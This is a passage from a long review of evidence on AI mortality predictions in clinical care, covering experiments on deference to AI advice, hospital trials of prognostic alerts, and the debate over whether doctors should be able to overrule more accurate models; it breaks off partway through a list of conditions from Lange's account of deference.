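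AI advice can help doctors even when they don't follow it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians six difficult cases in which the AI often performed poorly. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with the 31.8% they would have reached by always following the AI. Those who received less prescriptive advice chose it in 42.9%.

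Sivaraman and colleagues think that a weak recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the case. The weight of advice would not capture this benefit. If a doctor sees a bad suggestion, thinks again and moves away from it, the weight is negative, and researchers usually record it as 0, the same score a doctor would get without reading the suggestion.

### Displayed confidence

Some AI systems show how likely their answer is to be right. A survival estimate already does this, since an 8% chance of survival implies 92% confidence that the patient will die. Researchers have tested whether such figures help people decide when to rely on an AI system.

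Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to guess whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Those who saw the AI's confidence relied on the AI more when its confidence was high, but their final guesses were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people also need knowledge the AI lacks, so that they can do better when it is unsure. The alignment theorem of Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez gives another reason why well-calibrated confidence may not be enough. *Engaging with AI* (2025), however, reports that displaying confidence raised reliance on correct advice and reduced it on incorrect advice.

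People's confidence in their own judgement can also drift towards the AI's, as participants' did in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025). This helped underconfident people when the AI was more confident than they were, but harmed overconfident people when the AI was even more confident. By the same process, a doctor who is too sure that a patient will die could become even surer after seeing a 3% estimate of survival.

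Greater confidence in a decision is weak evidence that the decision is better. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, whether or not they saw an explanation. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), kidney specialists and obstetricians were more confident with an AI's help, but their diagnoses were not significantly more accurate.

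Telling people how accurate an AI is may not persuade them to make full use of it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Participants answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, so most would have done better by copying it.

People can learn to interpret a badly calibrated AI. Participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) repeatedly predicted from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right. They learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence, and even for an AI that was less accurate when it was more confident. This kind of learning depends on finding out whether the AI was right, which a doctor cannot do after withdrawing treatment.

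### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied advice from a robot with no skill. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed, and participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

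The robot's responses were random. It had told participants that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that it was guessing, and the researchers never revealed the correct answers during the task.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
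| Accuracy before the robot's response | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed with them, almost nobody changed their answer. The robot's appearance mattered little. In the second experiment, people changed their identifications in 65% of disagreements with a plain machine that answered by text, compared with 68% of disagreements with a humanlike robot.

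Changing one's answer can be reasonable if the robot is more accurate. Suppose a participant is right 60% of the time, the robot is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Only the robot is right in 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of rounds, and only the participant is right in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%, so the robot is right in about 73% of their disagreements. Participants in the second experiment did rate the robot as more capable than themselves, but they were mistaken to believe this without evidence.

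They would also have struggled to discover the mistake. The robot disagreed with them in six of the 12 rounds. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed about four times with someone who was right 72% of the time. Few people would notice a difference of two rounds.

Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not represent real military targeting, and they call for tests with soldiers, police and emergency medical staff. Participants seemed to take it seriously, since they were less willing to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round. The result shows that people may defer to a machine before they have any reason to trust it, at least when they are unsure and cannot check its answers.

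Machines can also influence judgements of value. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work with a robot or human advisor for three months. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. When the advisor recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 30 cadets (48%) changed their answer, and the robot was as influential as the human. Of those 30, 28 changed again when the advisor recommended protecting civilians.

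The advice gave the cadets no new facts. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers just because the researchers asked again. But if the advice caused even some of the changes, a hospital tool that adds "consider palliative care" to an estimate of 8% could influence a clinician's threshold for treatment as well as their estimate of the probability.

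### Aversion, appreciation and automation bias

Researchers describe how people respond to algorithms with three terms that seem to contradict one another. Algorithm aversion means that people stop relying on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Algorithm appreciation means that people give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. Automation bias means that people follow a machine even when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

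The same habit can look like appreciation, under-use or automation bias, depending on what an experiment measures. Suppose a doctor always gives a model's estimate a weight of 0.44 and a colleague's 0.31. An experiment that compares the two sources will show appreciation. If the model's typical error is half of hers, the best weight is 0.8, so an experiment that measures accuracy will show that she under-uses the model. Now suppose that her estimate of 60% was correct and the model's 90% came from a blood result that the chart clearly marks as another patient's. Her usual weight moves her to 73%, and an experiment that tests responses to wrong advice will show automation bias.

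Aversion in the original sense means losing trust in an algorithm after seeing it fail, so researchers can detect it only if participants see failures. Neither Bruun and colleagues nor Holbrook and colleagues let participants see outcomes between cases, so people could still lose trust later. The dermatologists' reluctance to switch does not establish aversion either, because people also give too little weight to advice from other people.

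The drone experiments are not a strict test of automation bias, because participants had only an uncertain memory to check the robot's answer against. The simulated ward is a better test, because the doctors had a chart, a monitor and a patient to examine. The doctors failed to stop about one in six unsafe recommendations.

*When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 420 American family and internal medicine doctors about a fictional AI tool. The study randomly varied whether the tool advised on prescribing an antidepressant or on referring a patient for an ADHD assessment, and how much information doctors received about how it worked. Neither difference affected how confident doctors said they were or how effective they thought the tool was. Doctors with previous experience of AI gave higher ratings, but the researchers could not assign that experience at random.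 The survey ended in January 2024, so it predates most of the AI tools that doctors now use.

Doctors' opinions of a tool may not predict how they use it. In the 2023 prescribing experiment, doctors' ratings of the AI's explanations were unrelated to how closely they followed its advice. Studies of behaviour should therefore carry more weight than surveys in judging whether doctors rely on a model too much or too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 reporting that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence.

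### What invented cases cannot show

Written cases usually omit what a doctor would know and the model would not, and such information is the best reason to depart from a model. Pálfi and colleagues gave GPs only facts that could affect the calculator's result. The summaries that Bruun and colleagues used left out how fast the patient was declining. A doctor who has seen a patient grip a hand might rightly give the same algorithm much less weight than she would in an online experiment.

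Experiments and hospitals can also differ in when the doctor sees the model's estimate. In a judge-advisor experiment, she must commit to her own estimate first. Hospital software may show the model's estimate first, and then nobody can calculate how much weight she gave it, because her own estimate may already reflect it. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that making people deliberate before they see an AI's advice could reduce excessive trust. If so, doctors may defer to models more in practice than in experiments that require a first estimate.

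An invented patient also has no outcome, so researchers who want to score accuracy must choose a substitute, as Parikh and colleagues did with their index. Studies that use real patients' scans sometimes need a substitute too. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) examines the diagnoses of 227 radiologists and counts them as accurate when they agree with the average judgement of five experts. If the experts share a mistake, a radiologist who avoids it gets a lower score.

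Finally, most of these experiments end after a single estimate or prescription, but a decision about life support can take several days and involve colleagues and a family who may not believe the number. A doctor might lower her estimate from 20% to 12% after seeing the model's and then agree to a time-limited trial that she would have offered anyway. If an experiment recorded only her estimates, the advice would appear to have a large effect, even though it had not changed the patient's treatment.

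## What changed when hospitals gave clinicians mortality predictions

Unlike experiments with invented cases, trials with real patients can show whether a prediction changes treatment. The first large trial, SUPPORT, took place in five American teaching hospitals between 1992 and 1994. Doctors received survival estimates for their seriously ill patients, but care did not measurably improve.

### Estimates without instructions

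The SUPPORT researchers first followed 4,301 patients to find out what was going wrong in their care. Only 47% of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid resuscitation, and 38% of the patients who died had spent at least ten days in intensive care (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995, *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*).

The trial included 4,804 patients. The researchers randomly assigned doctors, by specialty group, to receive extra help or to carry on as before. The help included a model's estimate of the patient's chance of being alive on each day of the next six months, with forecasts of disability and of the results of resuscitation. As part of the help, a specially trained nurse also talked to the patient, family and staff about the prognosis and the patient's wishes.

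In the group that received this help, 40% of patients discussed resuscitation with their doctor, compared with 37% in the other group. Doctors did not write do-not-resuscitate orders any earlier, and patients' pain did not improve. Patients in the group that received help spent about 3% fewer days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death, a difference that could easily be chance. Given the margin of error, a reduction of more than 13% is unlikely.

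Murphy, Kreling and colleagues (2000), in *Description of the SUPPORT Intervention*, found that the prognostic report reached the medical team on time in 83% of cases, so poor delivery is not an obvious explanation for the results. The nurses averaged 8.5 contacts with each patient, though only 3.5 with the doctors. In the first week, patients' own accounts of their wishes were unavailable in 56% of cases. Interviews with surrogates, who speak for patients unable to decide, filled some of this gap. Doctors therefore had a probability of survival for many patients before hearing from them how much they valued survival.

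Critics suggested that the SUPPORT intervention had been ineffective because doctors ignored the nurses, the nurses were too polite, or the reports presented the information badly. Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000), in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, examined ten such explanations and judged each inadequate. Several of these researchers had worked on SUPPORT, so they were assessing criticisms of their own trial.

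A more recent trial, REVEAL-HF, tested giving clinicians an estimate without a nurse. Ahmad, Desai and colleagues (2022), in *Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure*, randomly assigned 3,124 patients in the Yale New Haven hospitals to an alert or to usual care. The alert showed clinicians a patient's risk of dying within a year while they were using that patient's record, but recommended no treatment. In the alert group, 38.9% of patients returned to hospital within 30 days or died within a year, compared with 39.3% under usual care. Prescriptions, implanted defibrillators and referrals to palliative care did not differ significantly either.

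Tariq Ahmad, who led the trial, told Healio (2022) that clinicians don't know what to do with risk scores that come without recommendations. He also acknowledged to The Hospitalist that many clinicians may have paid little or no attention to the alert. Some may have learned nothing new from it, since the model's AUC was only 0.74. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, because doctors would prescribe the same drugs whether they ignored the number or believed it but saw no reason to change treatment.

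### The Pennsylvania cancer trial

Cancer clinics at the University of Pennsylvania went further and told clinicians what to consider doing. The clinics wanted more serious illness conversations, in which a clinician and patient discuss what the patient understands about the illness and what matters most to the patient. The clinicians had already been trained to hold these conversations.

Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, describe the weekly routine:

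1. On Thursday morning, an algorithm estimated the risk of death within 180 days for patients with appointments the following week.
2. It listed up to six patients with the highest risks for each clinician, leaving out anyone below 10%.
3. The clinician received an email with a link to the list, a count of their own recent conversations and a comparison with colleagues.
4. The clinician could tick a box to decline the reminder about any patient on the list.
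5. On the morning of the appointment, a text message reminded the clinician to consider a conversation, unless they had declined the reminder or someone had held one in the past two months.

A clinician who received the text could still decide not to have the conversation, and the routine included no instruction to change treatment. The published description of the list mentions patients' identities, previous conversations and the tick box, but not their percentages, so clinicians may have acted on the model's ranking without seeing a survival estimate.

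All clinics started under usual care. The researchers then introduced the routine to two groups of clinics at a time, in random order, every four weeks. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 20,506 patients over 40 weeks.

Clinicians recorded conversations at 3.4% of high-risk patients' visits under usual care and 13.5% under the new routine, so most visits still had no recorded conversation. The odds of a recorded conversation were about 4.5 times as high under the new routine in the raw figures, and 2.6 times as high after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and changes over time.

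Among patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or a checkpoint inhibitor (a type of immunotherapy) in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. The evidence for this is weaker because only 24 of the patients who died under usual care had received such late treatment, and because the estimated effect depends heavily on adjustment. The reduction in the odds was 30% before adjustment and 75% after it. Among high-risk patients alone, the share fell from 8.3% to 7.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant even after adjustment.

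This measure also counts only people who died, so it can't show whether anyone died sooner because they stopped a drug that was helping, or lived longer because they avoided a harmful one. About 12% of deaths happened in hospital, with or without the routine, and use of intensive care and hospices near the end of life did not clearly change. The researchers did not measure patients' quality of life or distress.

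The clinics introduced the predictions and prompts together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Clinicians under usual care were already receiving weekly emails that compared them with colleagues, so comparison alone probably doesn't explain the increase. Manz and colleagues suspect that sending reminders by default may have mattered most. Among patients the algorithm had not classed as high-risk, conversations also rose, from 0.9% to 3.0% of visits, even though the texts did not mention those patients.

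A trial could separate the effect of the probabilities from that of the reminders by sending one group of clinics the probabilities without reminders and another group the same number of reminders about patients chosen by cancer stage. If the second group had as many useful conversations as clinics using the model, a hospital could get the benefit without estimating anyone's survival.

### Notifications and default referrals

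Notifications on hospital wards have produced even larger increases in recorded conversations, though in weaker studies. *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality* (Chi, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a study at a community hospital in St Louis, where a model estimated each patient's risk of dying or entering a hospice within 30 days. A researcher checked the records of patients who scored above 0.25 and messaged the doctors of up to four of them a day to encourage a conversation.

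Doctors recorded conversations about goals of care with 60% of the 168 patients in the notification group, compared with 16% of similar patients at three nearby hospitals. Before the notifications began, the rates were 16% and 11%. The researchers did not randomise the hospitals, and the pandemic was changing care at all of them. More patients in the notification group left hospital with limits on resuscitation or other treatment, but after allowing for earlier differences between the hospitals, the researchers could not attribute the difference to the notifications.

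A smaller study at Duke, *Machine Learning for Targeted ACP in Cancer Patients* (2024), compared 88 cancer patients before notifications began with 77 afterwards. The share of hospital stays with a recorded conversation about future care rose from 2.3% to 80.5%. Resuscitation orders, intensive care admissions, hospice referrals and deaths did not differ between the groups. The conversations may have confirmed that patients wanted the care they were already getting, or doctors may have recorded them without acting on them, and the number of notes doesn't show which explanation is right.

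A randomised trial of 562 people with advanced cancer at 15 clinics in Tennessee made referral to palliative care the default. Parikh's *Algorithm-based palliative care in patients with cancer* (2025) reports more consultations and less cancer drug treatment near the end of life. Consultations rose from 8.3% to 43.9%, and chemotherapy in the last 14 days of life fell from 16.1% to 6.5%, according to The ASCO Post's *How Embedding an Algorithm-Based Referral System Into Electronic Health Records*.

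Both doctors and patients could refuse the default. CancerNetwork's *Intervention Increases Palliative Cancer Care Consultations, Lowers EOL Care* reports that doctors opted out for about one patient in ten, and that 166 of the remaining 265 patients agreed to palliative care. Patients' decisions limited the default much more than doctors' did. The trial found no difference in quality of life or in how heard and understood patients felt.

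The Tennessee algorithm gave patients a score from 0 to 20 based on medical and psychosocial risk factors, not a probability of death. This simple score changed care, while REVEAL-HF's mortality estimates did not, so the action a tool prompts may matter more than a precise probability. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two trials involved different illnesses and settings.

### Alerts that led to more care

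Some alerts prompt staff to watch a patient more closely or treat them sooner. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of one such alert with 39 doctors and 15,965 patients in Taiwan. An AI model estimated each patient's risk of death using an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. It sent doctors a warning when the patient's score was higher than 95% of scores in a reference population. About one in ten emergency and hospital patients exceeded this level.

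Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, a difference of about seven deaths per 1,000 patients. The reduction occurred mainly among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, whose death rate was 31% lower with alerts. These patients also received more intensive care, which could explain the benefit, but the researchers did not establish how the alerts saved lives.

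The overall result only just reached statistical significance, with a plausible reduction in deaths of 1% to 30%. Lin and colleagues disclose that many of the researchers could profit from the algorithm's use outside Taiwan's military hospitals. The trial is good evidence that a mortality alert can save lives, but another hospital might see a much smaller effect.

A similar technology had no such effect when it didn't change what doctors did. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025) describes a randomised trial of an AI tool for detecting a weakly pumping heart. Doctors ordered heart ultrasounds for about 17% of patients whether or not the tool was used, and deaths did not differ significantly between the groups.

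The 2025 CONCERN trial tested an early warning system for patient deterioration in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. Its model uses patterns in nurses' records, which may reflect a nurse's worry about a patient before the vital signs change. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in units with the system, compared with 0.95% in units without it, or one fewer death per 250 admissions. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%, according to Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, so the system appears to have saved lives partly by getting patients more treatment.

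In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine studies of AI systems in live use, none of which covered CONCERN. Only the Taiwanese mortality-alert trial was both randomised and designed primarily to measure deaths. In a non-randomised study of 19 American hospitals, nurses working remotely reviewed the model's hourly scores, and deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16% lower than at hospitals that did not yet have the system. Taj and colleagues conclude that who receives an alert and how they respond seem to matter as much as the model's ability to rank patients.

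### Comparing the actions

The evidence differs greatly according to what a prediction prompts people to do.

| Prompted action | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None specified | Randomised trial by Ahmad and colleagues | No detectable change in care or deaths |
| Conversation | Randomised trial by Manz and colleagues | More conversations and probably less late cancer treatment |
| Palliative care referral | Randomised trial by Parikh | More consultations and less late chemotherapy |
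| Monitoring or earlier treatment | Randomised trials by Lin and colleagues and of CONCERN | Fewer deaths |
| Withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment | No randomised trial apparent | Unknown |

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the prediction is used. In the Pennsylvania trial, 65% of patients classed as high-risk were still alive at the end of follow-up. That is acceptable for choosing which patients to talk to, because a patient who lives for years may still benefit from discussing what matters to them. A mistaken alert for closer monitoring can waste staff time or an intensive care bed, but if doctors withdraw a ventilator because of a false alarm, a patient who could have survived dies.

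In the two cancer trials that found less treatment near the end of life, clinicians received prompts to talk to patients or refer them, and decisions about drugs came afterwards. Neither trial tested a rule for stopping treatment, so they give little support to a hospital that wants to stop it whenever a patient's estimated chance of survival falls below 10%.

In the SUPPORT study, doctors received survival estimates for patients who might spend their last days on a ventilator. The doctors were free to use the estimates as they wished, and the time patients spent on ventilators or in intensive care before death did not clearly change.

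*Do Objective Estimates of Chances for Survival Influence Decisions to Withhold or Withdraw Treatment?* (Knaus, Rauss and colleagues, 1990) describes a French study of decisions to limit or stop treatment. The researchers planned to give doctors in 25 intensive care units daily survival estimates for patients with several failing organs, but 17 units took part in this stage. They compared the doctors' decisions with those from an earlier period, so anything else that changed between the periods could also have affected the results.

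The newer studies leave intensive care largely untested. Chi and colleagues excluded patients already in intensive care, and Taj and colleagues excluded studies of closed intensive care units. Doctors treating the woman with pneumonia could cite encouraging evidence from cancer clinics and ordinary wards for using the 8% estimate as a reason to talk to her daughter, but no comparable evidence for using it to stop her ventilator.

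A trial of withdrawal would also need a measure of success other than the number of deaths. More deaths in hospitals that used the model could mean that doctors stopped treatment that would have worked, or that they stopped prolonging the deaths of people who wanted comfort care. *The PALLI-AI Framework* (2026) describes care that matches the patient's goals as the most important outcome in research on serious illness. To measure it, researchers would have to record patients' wishes before doctors saw the estimate, then check whether patients who wanted to continue treatment were more likely to die in hospitals that used the model than in those that didn't.

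## Whether a person should be able to overrule a more accurate model

In the last section's trials, clinicians could disregard the model's output. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (the medical journal JAMA, August 2026) that this freedom will soon make some kinds of care worse. They say that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors at a task, doctors who correct its output will add more errors than they remove.

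### The case against overrides

Emanuel and colleagues say AI already matches or outperforms doctors at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. They expect AI to be ready to do some of this work alone by 2030.

The five tasks include neither predicting death nor judging whether a life is worth prolonging. The argument could extend to survival estimates, because a hospital can compare at least some of them with what happens to patients. But it can't extend to the treatment threshold, because no later event could show that the woman with pneumonia was wrong to value survival at 30 times the burden of treatment.

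Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) gives two reasons why doctors might make good AI output worse. People often distrust algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and highly trained experts distrust them most. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose skills, as some endoscopists apparently have after using it during colonoscopies.

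Removing the doctor's correction would change who authorises treatment. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, divide clinical AI into five levels of autonomy. At the third, software prepares an order that a person must authorise for each patient. At the fourth, the software acts within set limits without that authorisation. The JAMA argument supports the fourth level for any of the five tasks at which AI is clearly better, whereas Liu and Liu regard moving to that level as optional.

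Two of the people who wrote the article could profit from such a change. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI. Their interests are a good reason to examine the evidence closely, but part of the central claim is arithmetic that anyone can check.

### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 5% of them wrong. A reviewer may correct some of the 50 errors but may also spoil some of the 950 right answers. Let c be the share of errors the reviewer corrects and s the share of right answers the reviewer spoils. The review improves accuracy only if

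50c > 950s

The reviewer must therefore be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. This becomes harder as the model improves.

| Model's error rate | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to override a wrong answer | Right answers a reviewer can spoil while correcting 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 15% |
| 5% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.06% |

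Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that doctors who correct an AI that is right 99.9% of the time can introduce errors.

In other words, the model must be wrong in more than half of the cases that the reviewer overrides. This doesn't require the reviewer to be more accurate than the model overall. A doctor who overrides twice in 1,000 cases, both times because the blood sample came from another patient, improves the results even if she would be much less accurate than the model on her own.

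Doctors who override freely may fail the test. In the simulated ward, intensive care doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. If 5% of a real system's recommendations were unsafe, doctors behaving like this would stop about 42 unsafe recommendations in every 1,000, along with 276 safe ones. They would stop more unsafe recommendations than safe ones only if more than about 26% of the recommendations were unsafe. That comparison is too harsh on the doctors, though, because one who stops a safe dose may choose another safe dose, whereas letting an unsafe one through could kill the patient.

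In decisions about life support, it matters greatly whether a mistake ends treatment for a patient who would have survived or continues it for one who will die anyway. Suppose a system recommends withdrawing treatment from 1,000 patients, 50 of whom would survive if it continued. Doctors override the system for 30 of those 50, and also for 285 of the 950 who will die anyway. By the number of errors alone, overriding the system looks much worse than following it, because the overrides correct 30 errors and add 285.

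If all of these patients valued survival at 30 times the burden of treatment, as the woman does, the overrides would bring a net gain of 30 × 30 − 285 = 615, counting one patient's burden as 1. If they valued it at five times the burden, like the man who hated the ventilator, there would be a net loss, since 30 × 5 − 285 = −135. The 315 patients the doctors kept on treatment had a 9.5% chance of survival, above the woman's threshold of 3% but below the man's 17%. Doctors can therefore be right to override the model even if they are wrong about who will survive in nine out of ten overrides.

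A system that took the woman's values into account would not have recommended withdrawing treatment from these patients, since even the group's 5% chance is above her threshold. A doctor who accepts the model's 5% and continues treatment for that reason is not claiming to predict better than the model, so the JAMA argument gives no reason to stop the doctor.

### What happens when people work with AI

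Experiments support the claim that people tend to worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations, and a positive number means the person and AI together did better.

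| People with AI, compared with | Difference |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| AI alone, where AI was better | −0.54 |
| People alone, where people were better | +0.46 |

In two of the tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds, an AI was right 73% of the time. People judged about 55% of the reviews correctly alone and about 69% with the AI, so for every 100 reviews they changed about four more of its right answers than its wrong ones. With the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors per 100 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

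The results behind these averages varied widely between experiments, most of which did not involve doctors. Comparing the combination with either the person or the model alone, whichever scored better, also makes the combination look slightly worse than it is, because chance can inflate the higher score.

Newer AI has not removed the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. As of October 2026, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers also checked only a small sample of the agents' work.

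Studies in medicine have had similar results. The JAMA article cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. In *RareLens* (2026), a study of a model for rare diseases, doctors did considerably better with the model's help, but still worse than the model alone.

Doctors also miss many of an AI's errors. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult accurate AI advice on six written cases averaged 84.9% on a test of diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained planted errors on three of the cases averaged 73.3%. In an American study that Bihorac also cites, 457 clinicians were 11.3 percentage points less accurate at diagnosing acute respiratory failure after seeing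 biased AI predictions than they had been unaided. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had used did little to help.

These results weaken the case for human review as a safety measure, but they don't show that removing the reviewer is safe. If the AI is systematically biased and reviewers catch a few of its errors, removing the reviewers would leave those errors uncorrected too.

Better design may help people decide when to overrule a model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment with several AIs that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When it separated them better, people using the AI more often did better than either they or the AI did alone. A reviewer can use such confidence levels to decide where to look for errors.

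Another option is to let a model estimate the chance of survival while a person decides what chance is worth taking. The 2026 analysis modestly supports this approach. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although the analysis did not show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

AI may not yet meet the condition of being consistently better at predicting survival in intensive care. In the studies in the first section, clinicians ranked patients about as well as the models did, or better. But the European staff were too pessimistic, so a well-calibrated model could still give better probabilities.

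### Replies from doctors

Most of the studies that compare AI with doctors use simulated or written cases. For this reason, the cardiologist Eric Topol says that AI's superiority in real care "remains unproven", as Southwick reports. A 2026 review of the evidence, *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, says that success on written cases does not establish safety or effectiveness with patients. In one study that the JAMA article cites, an AI system correctly diagnosed about four times as many difficult cases as doctors did, but the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

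Emanuel and colleagues accept that most of their evidence is simulated, and say that rules on liability, regulation and payment make it hard to test AI alone on patients. But they cite one randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI, compared with more than 56 days under doctors' usual care. That trial is good evidence for a narrow task whose results soon become visible, which is very different from making decisions about life support.

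Robert Wachter, a doctor who has written a book on AI in medicine, accepts that AI will often do better when someone has already selected the facts. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer him with a study of 461 real online visits in which an AI questioned the patients and recommended treatment. Doctors could see the AI's recommendations, but their own were worse.

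This is stronger evidence than a test on written cases, but it is limited to simple complaints. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that these were mostly respiratory or urinary, and that the AI's confidence was too low to recommend anything in 21% of cases. A system that leaves hard cases to doctors is also different from one that replaces doctors.

Accuracy at separate tasks may not lead to better health. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, where a language model improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial tested clinicians with AI, so Emanuel could reply that the clinicians limited the benefit. The trial still shows that hospitals should measure patient outcomes as well as the quality of records. Wachter adds that patients value things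 doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatment. For the woman's daughter, these might include an honest conversation about what 8% means.

The main American professional bodies oppose replacing doctors' judgement. In June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (AMA, 2026) makes doctors responsible for balancing competing risks and for decisions that reflect each patient's preferences. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine.

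The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2024), which represents internal medicine doctors, recommended limiting AI to a supportive role in clinical decisions. It also wants doctors to remain able to decide without AI in case the technology becomes unavailable. In its 2026 ethics paper, summarised in RheumNow's *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice* (2026), the ACP asks doctors to use AI in ways that promote their independent judgement.

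On 30 September, the day after the American health secretary praised AI second opinions, the two bodies and four others issued a joint statement. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed than doctors* (Littrell, 2026) reports that they objected to portraying AI as inherently better informed than doctors.

These statements describe the role doctors should have, but they don't address the claim that doctors' corrections make a more accurate model's predictions worse. The organisations also have members whose work is at stake. The statements' emphasis on patients' preferences is more persuasive for life support than for reading a scan, because two people with the same chance of survival may need opposite decisions about life support.

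### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers have a similar dispute about how to treat the judgement of a more reliable source. Preemptionists think a doctor who recognises that a model is more reliable should let its output replace her own reasons, while defenders of the total evidence view think she should weigh the output together with her other reasons.

The main argument for replacement is that if the model has been right more often than the doctor, mixing her opinion with its output seems bound to make the prediction less accurate than the model's alone. That follows if the model already has all her information and uses it at least as well as she does, but not if she has information the model lacks, such as the patient's grip in the earlier bedside example.

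Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, defends the total evidence view. Lange argues that people may wrongly assume an AI has already considered their reasons because it has been right so often. It also shows no hesitation or self-doubt, which makes its failures harder to notice. A doctor who drops her own reasons in favour of an unexplained output also loses the means of checking it. Lange therefore proposes deferring to a sufficiently reliable AI by default, but withholding or reconsidering that deference if

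- the question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the AI,
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors,
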